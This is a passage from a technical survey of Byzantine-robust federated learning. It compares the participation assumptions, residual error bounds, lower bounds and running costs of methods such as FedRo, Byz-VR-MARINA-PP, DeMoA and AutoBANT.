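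A minimum round size works better against them. If the server waits until 21 different workers have reported, ten Byzantine workers cannot form a majority, whichever rounds they choose. The reports must come from different workers, or the attackers could reach the minimum by reporting repeatedly. This is practical against ten attackers but not against 100,000.

### Which guarantees depend on random sampling

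The methods differ in what their theorems assume about participation:

| Method | Who may take part |
|---|---|
| Data and Diggavi's filter | Any selection in which at most about a third are Byzantine |
| FedRo | A uniform random sample |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP | A uniform random sample in small rounds, and every worker in large rounds for the smallest residual |
| DeMoA | Everyone in the first round, then each worker independently with the same probability q |
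| AutoBANT | Any selection with at least one honest worker |
| DynaBRO | Any selection with an honest majority throughout the round |
| β-StoSign | Each worker independently with the same probability q |

FedRo depends most directly on random sampling, because nothing else keeps Byzantine workers below the level it can tolerate. AutoBANT depends on it least, because Molodtsov and colleagues' limit on differences in data applies to any group of honest workers.

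Byz-VR-MARINA-PP could work without random sampling in its small rounds. Clipping limits the error in each one, whoever takes part, so the proof could treat every small round as bad. In the earlier example with 20 workers, setting p_G to zero in the formula allows a step size of 1/(25.5ℓ), slightly larger than the 1/(29.9ℓ) for random samples. The large rounds remain vulnerable because attackers could dominate them if many honest workers were offline.

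In DeMoA, attackers gain no extra influence by joining often or choosing small rounds, because each has only one stored vector. But unequal participation by honest workers is a problem. The algorithm of Otsuka and colleagues shrinks all stored vectors at a rate based on the same q. If an honest worker actually joins with probability q_i and its gradient stays constant, its stored vector settles at an average of q_i/q times that gradient. A phone that is online half as often as the server assumes therefore has half the influence it should, even if there are no attackers.

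## What error remains in each method, and at what cost

When honest workers have different data, Byzantine workers can cause an error that no method removes completely. Lower bounds show how much of the error in a method's guarantee is unavoidable. The rest comes from the method's design or from a loose proof.

### An error that no server can avoid

Suppose ten workers take part in every round, two of them are Byzantine, and the server learns every worker's claimed loss function exactly. Eight workers claim x²/2, and two claim x²/2 − 4x. The server cannot rule out either of these explanations:

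- The two odd workers are Byzantine. The average honest loss is x²/2, with its minimum at 0.
- The two odd workers are honest, and two of the other eight are Byzantine workers imitating the rest. The average loss of the eight honest workers is x²/2 − x, with its minimum at 1.

The reports are the same in both cases, so the server must return the same x. The honest gradient is x in one case and x − 1 in the other. The best compromise is x = 0.5, where the squared gradient is 0.25 either way. In the case with two honest odd workers, the heterogeneity ζ² is 3. With n workers and B attackers, the same construction gives a squared gradient of at least

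δζ²/(4(1 − 2δ))

which is of order δζ² while δ is well below one half.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no optimisation algorithm, however many gradients it computes, can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of δζ², or an excess loss below the order of δζ²/μ when the losses are μ-strongly convex. Some error remains because the server cannot always tell whether an unusual report comes from an attacker, whom it should ignore, or from an honest worker with rare and valuable data.

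A stricter assumption about the data lowers the bound. If every honest gradient must lie within ζ_max of the average, the odd workers can't differ as much from the rest, and the construction gives an error of only order δ²ζ_max², the same order as Momentum Screening achieves.

The unavoidable error grows if honest workers disagree more where the gradient is large. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, bound the disagreement by ζ² + ω²‖∇f(x)‖². They proved that robust gradient descent with worker momentum and an aggregator with coefficient κ has a residual of order

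κζ²/(1 − κω²)

Without momentum, the numerator is κ(σ² + ζ²). Matching lower bounds show that neither expression can be improved for these two algorithms if κ is all that is known about the aggregator. With 10% Byzantine workers, κ is at least 0.125. At that minimum, raising ω² from 0 to 4 doubles the residual, and at ω² = 8 the residual becomes infinite. This agrees with the general limit on the Byzantine fraction in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), which is 1/(2 + ω²), or 10% for ω² = 8.

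With trusted data, the server can tell which explanation is true. In the example with ten workers, a trial set that represents all honest workers would have a gradient of 0 or −1 at x = 0, depending on the explanation. Ruan and colleagues therefore treat methods like BANT, which use trusted data, as a separate class, and note that servers often have no such data.

### Tight bounds under full participation

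Shi and colleagues asked how small the lasting error can be, and how many gradients a method needs to get close to it, when the server combines reports using the worst robust aggregator with a given κ. They proved the lower bound on the lasting error without using any Byzantine workers, by constructing two sets of honest losses with different minima and an aggregator that returns the same vector for both while still satisfying the definition of robustness.

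In the table, ε is the additional error in the gradient norm that the user will accept, and F₀ is the initial excess loss. One query means that every honest worker computes one stochastic gradient. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| | Strongly convex | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting error, lower bound | √κ·ζ | √κ·ζ |
| Lasting error of their method | √(L/μ)·√κ·ζ | √κ·ζ |
| Queries, lower bound | κσ²/ε² + σ²/((1 − δ)nε²) + √(L/μ) | LF₀κσ²/ε⁴ + LF₀σ²/((1 − δ)nε⁴) + LF₀/ε² |
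| Queries of their method | Both noise terms larger by (L/μ)^(3/2) | Same as the lower bound |

Attackers reduce the benefit of cooperation because adding workers shrinks the noise term with n but not the one with κ. At δ = 10% and the lowest possible κ, the κ term is the larger of the two once there are more than eight honest workers, so adding workers beyond that saves few queries.

Shi and colleagues describe their bounds as tight in both cases, but the strongly convex bound is tight only if L/μ is treated as a constant. The extra factor in the lasting error appears when their proof converts excess loss into a gradient norm. Their bound on the excess loss itself has a lasting error of 48κζ²/μ, without that factor. Ordinary robust gradient descent with exact gradients converges more slowly but also avoids the factor, since the calculation in the first section gives a squared gradient of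 κζ² for any smooth loss.

Some methods described earlier need only 1/ε³ or 1/ε² rounds on non-convex losses. This is consistent with the table because their workers compute gradients on the same batch at two models or occasionally compute exact gradients, and the lower bound applies only to methods that do neither.

Comparing these norm bounds with the squared bounds in other papers takes a conversion. Since

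(E‖∇f‖)² ≤ E‖∇f‖²

squaring their lower bound gives a valid lower bound of order κζ² on the squared gradient. Upper bounds convert only in the other direction: a bound of 0.01 on the expected square guarantees an expected norm of at most 0.1, but a few very large gradients can make the expected square large even when the expected norm is small. The accuracy target changes as well. A norm of ε = 0.1 corresponds to a squared gradient of 0.01, so a cost of 1/ε⁴ in one paper and a cost of one over the square of the target in another are the same.

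### Does sampling raise the lower bound?

The lower bound of order δζ² also applies to servers that sample workers, because a server that receives every worker's report could ignore some of them. There appears to be no published proof that the residual error must grow as participation falls, and Otsuka and colleagues have dropped their earlier claim to have one. The closest published result is the converse by Allouah and colleagues about samples that are too small, but it does not give a lower bound on the resulting error.

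A server can avoid most of the increase in the heterogeneity part by freezing the model while it collects reports, as described for DeMoA. Suppose 10% of a very large population is Byzantine and the server can contact only ten workers per round. After 37 rounds, it has 370 reports for one step. That is just above FedRo's threshold for an order-optimal error over 500 steps, and κ can then be as low as 0.28. Waiting longer brings κ closer to 0.125, its value under full participation. The random choice of honest workers adds some error, but smaller steps average it out, so sampling makes training take longer without reducing final accuracy.

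Gradient noise is harder to remove. In the earlier example with reports of 3.16 and 0, a server can tell noise from an attack only if it receives repeated reports from the same workers. If the population is so large that no worker takes part twice, each new report is 3.16 with probability 0.1 whether the cause is noise or an attack, so the server cannot tell the two cases apart. In one of them, its estimate has a squared error of at least 0.025, however long training lasts.

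In general, this bound is δσ²/(4(1 − δ)) if each worker computes one gradient and of order δσ²/H if each computes H. Allouah and colleagues left open whether a method could remove FedRo's noise term in the federated setting. By this argument, no method can remove it if workers never return and cannot compute exact gradients. DeMoA removes the noise because its workers return many times, and Byz-VR-MARINA-PP does so because its workers sometimes compute exact gradients.

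### The methods side by side

The remaining error can come from gradient noise, which makes malicious updates harder to detect, and from differences between honest workers' data. Sparse participation can multiply both. The table gives the order of each method's remaining error, measured by the squared gradient norm, on non-convex losses.

| Method | Losses covered | Residual error | Largest tolerated δ | Byzantine-majority round | What the server must store or know |
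|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Diggavi's filter | Strongly convex, non-convex | H(1 + d/C)σ²/m + Hζ² | About a third of every sample | Theorem assumes there are none | A variance threshold that depends on σ², ζ² and H |
| FedRo | Non-convex | κ(σ²/H + ζ²), with κ for C reports | Below ½, if C is large enough | No protection; unlikely if C is large enough | An upper limit on δ |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP | Non-convex, Polyak-Łojasiewicz | δζ²/p as published, δζ² by a shorter proof | Below ½, depending on the aggregator | Clipping limits the damage in small rounds | The last aggregate, the smoothness constant and a limit on δ |
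| DeMoA | Non-convex | δζ² | Below ½ and below 1/(60c(ω² + α(1 − q))) | Attackers stay a minority of the aggregator's inputs | One vector per worker, q and a limit on δ |
| BANT and AutoBANT | Convex (BANT), non-convex (AutoBANT) | ζ_max² + e_N | Any, with at least one honest participant | Guarantee still holds | N trusted examples |
| DynaBRO | Convex, non-convex | None if data are identical and few rounds are disturbed | Below ½ in every round | No protection | A strict limit on gradient noise |
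| β-StoSign | Non-convex | Measured differently; part of it grows as 1/q | At q = 10%, 1.5% or 10%, depending on what the adversary knows | Model moves by at most η√d | A limit on every gradient coordinate |

The effect of sampling on the remaining error depends on the method. FedRo's κ rises with the number of attackers it must tolerate. For a sample of 100 workers and δ = 10%, the lower bound from Chen and colleagues implies that κ is at least 0.41, even in a round with the expected ten attackers. This is more than three times the 0.125 of full participation.

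Malinovsky and colleagues' published bound for Byz-VR-MARINA-PP contains a factor of 1/p, but the shorter proof removes it if every worker joins the large rounds. DeMoA has no such factor. Otsuka and colleagues contrast this with decentralised learning, where workers communicate only with their neighbours. Existing bounds for decentralised learning grow as 1/γ², where γ is small when the network is poorly connected.

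DeMoA pays for sparse participation in its condition on δ instead, and meeting that condition with a small α means using older gradients.

### One set of numbers

The table uses δ = 10%, σ² = 10, ζ² = 1, H = 10 and p = 0.01. FedRo samples 100 workers and tolerates 26 Byzantine ones. Every aggregator has the lowest possible κ, which also replaces δ in the formulas for Byz-VR-MARINA-PP and DeMoA. In Data and Diggavi's method, workers use one example per step. The table omits all other numerical constants, so it compares only orders of magnitude.

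| Method | Noise | Heterogeneity | Factor from sampling | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the lower bound | 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Robust gradient descent, all workers, no momentum, H = 1 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Data and Diggavi's filter | 100 | 10 | 1 or more | 110 or more |
| FedRo | 0.125 | 0.125 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, published bound | 0 | 0.125 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, shorter proof | 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
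| DeMoA | 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| AutoBANT | 0 | 1 or more | 1 | 1 or more |

In Data and Diggavi's bound, a small sample multiplies part of the noise by 1 + 3d/(2C), which is about 300 for the network in their experiments if C is 100. AutoBANT's entry is at least 1 because ζ_max² is never smaller than ζ², and using a finite trial set adds further error. DynaBRO has no entry because its theorem assumes identical data, and β-StoSign has none because its theorem bounds the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.

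The ranking depends on the chosen values. When p is above about 0.12, even the published bound for Byz-VR-MARINA-PP falls below FedRo's. If all honest workers have the same data, the residuals of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP and DeMoA are zero and FedRo's is 0.54. More local steps reduce FedRo's residual, but only down to 0.54, while Data and Diggavi's residual keeps growing.

Restoring the constants also reverses the ranking. FedRo's residual, previously the smaller of the two, becomes 626, while the published residual for Byz-VR-MARINA-PP becomes 240 with c = 1. Neither is useful as a prediction. If L is 1 and the starting loss is 10 above the minimum, smoothness alone guarantees that the squared gradient norm at the starting point is at most 20, so neither residual guarantees that training improves on the untrained model.

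The methods also differ in what they cost to run. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, about 100 of them take part in a typical round, and the model is ResNet-18:

- FedRo needs 100 reports per round and stores no old ones.
- Byz-VR-MARINA-PP needs 109 reports per round on average, because all 1,000 workers take part in one round in a hundred. In those rounds every honest worker must go through its whole dataset.
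- DeMoA needs about 100 reports per round after the first, and the server stores about 45 gigabytes of old vectors.
- AutoBANT can work with far fewer reports, but someone has to collect and check the trusted data, and the server has to compute many gradients on them in every round.

### Limits of the comparison

The theorems behind these tables give different guarantees. FedRo's bound excludes runs in which any round exceeds the tolerance, whereas DeMoA's includes them. The theorems of Data and Diggavi and of BANT limit the disagreement of every honest worker, while most of the others limit only the average. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP's guarantee depends on the smoothness of the loss on each example, which can be much worse than that of the average loss. The participation model also matters. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* points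 out that defences based on workers' past behaviour typically assume independent sampling in each round, which is unrealistic for satellites or for phones that charge overnight.

Worst-case bounds predict poorly which method works best. For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, Shi and colleagues list coefficients of 8 for Krum and about 23 for centered clipping, so Krum has the better guarantee. But when Karimireddy and colleagues tested both methods with the same numbers of workers, different data on each worker and the mimic attack, centered clipping reached 91.5% accuracy and Krum 37.3%.

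Algorithms with near-optimal theoretical guarantees have had little testing in practice. Shi and colleagues ran only the simplest of their three algorithms, because the two that match their lower bounds most closely need complicated tuning. They tested it on handwritten digits, using 10 workers for logistic regression and 30 for a neural network. It usually did better than robust gradient descent with or without momentum, though ordinary momentum was also competitive on the neural network.

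Few experiments compare the methods for partial participation with each other. Otsuka and colleagues came closest to doing so, but they tested the clipping heuristic instead of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP. At 10% participation, their version of robust federated averaging sampled between two and three of the 25 workers per round on average. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, FedRo's sample-size threshold is 57, which exceeds the total number of workers, so its theory would require all 25 to take part. The experiments therefore do not compare DeMoA with FedRo at a sample size that FedRo's theorem covers.
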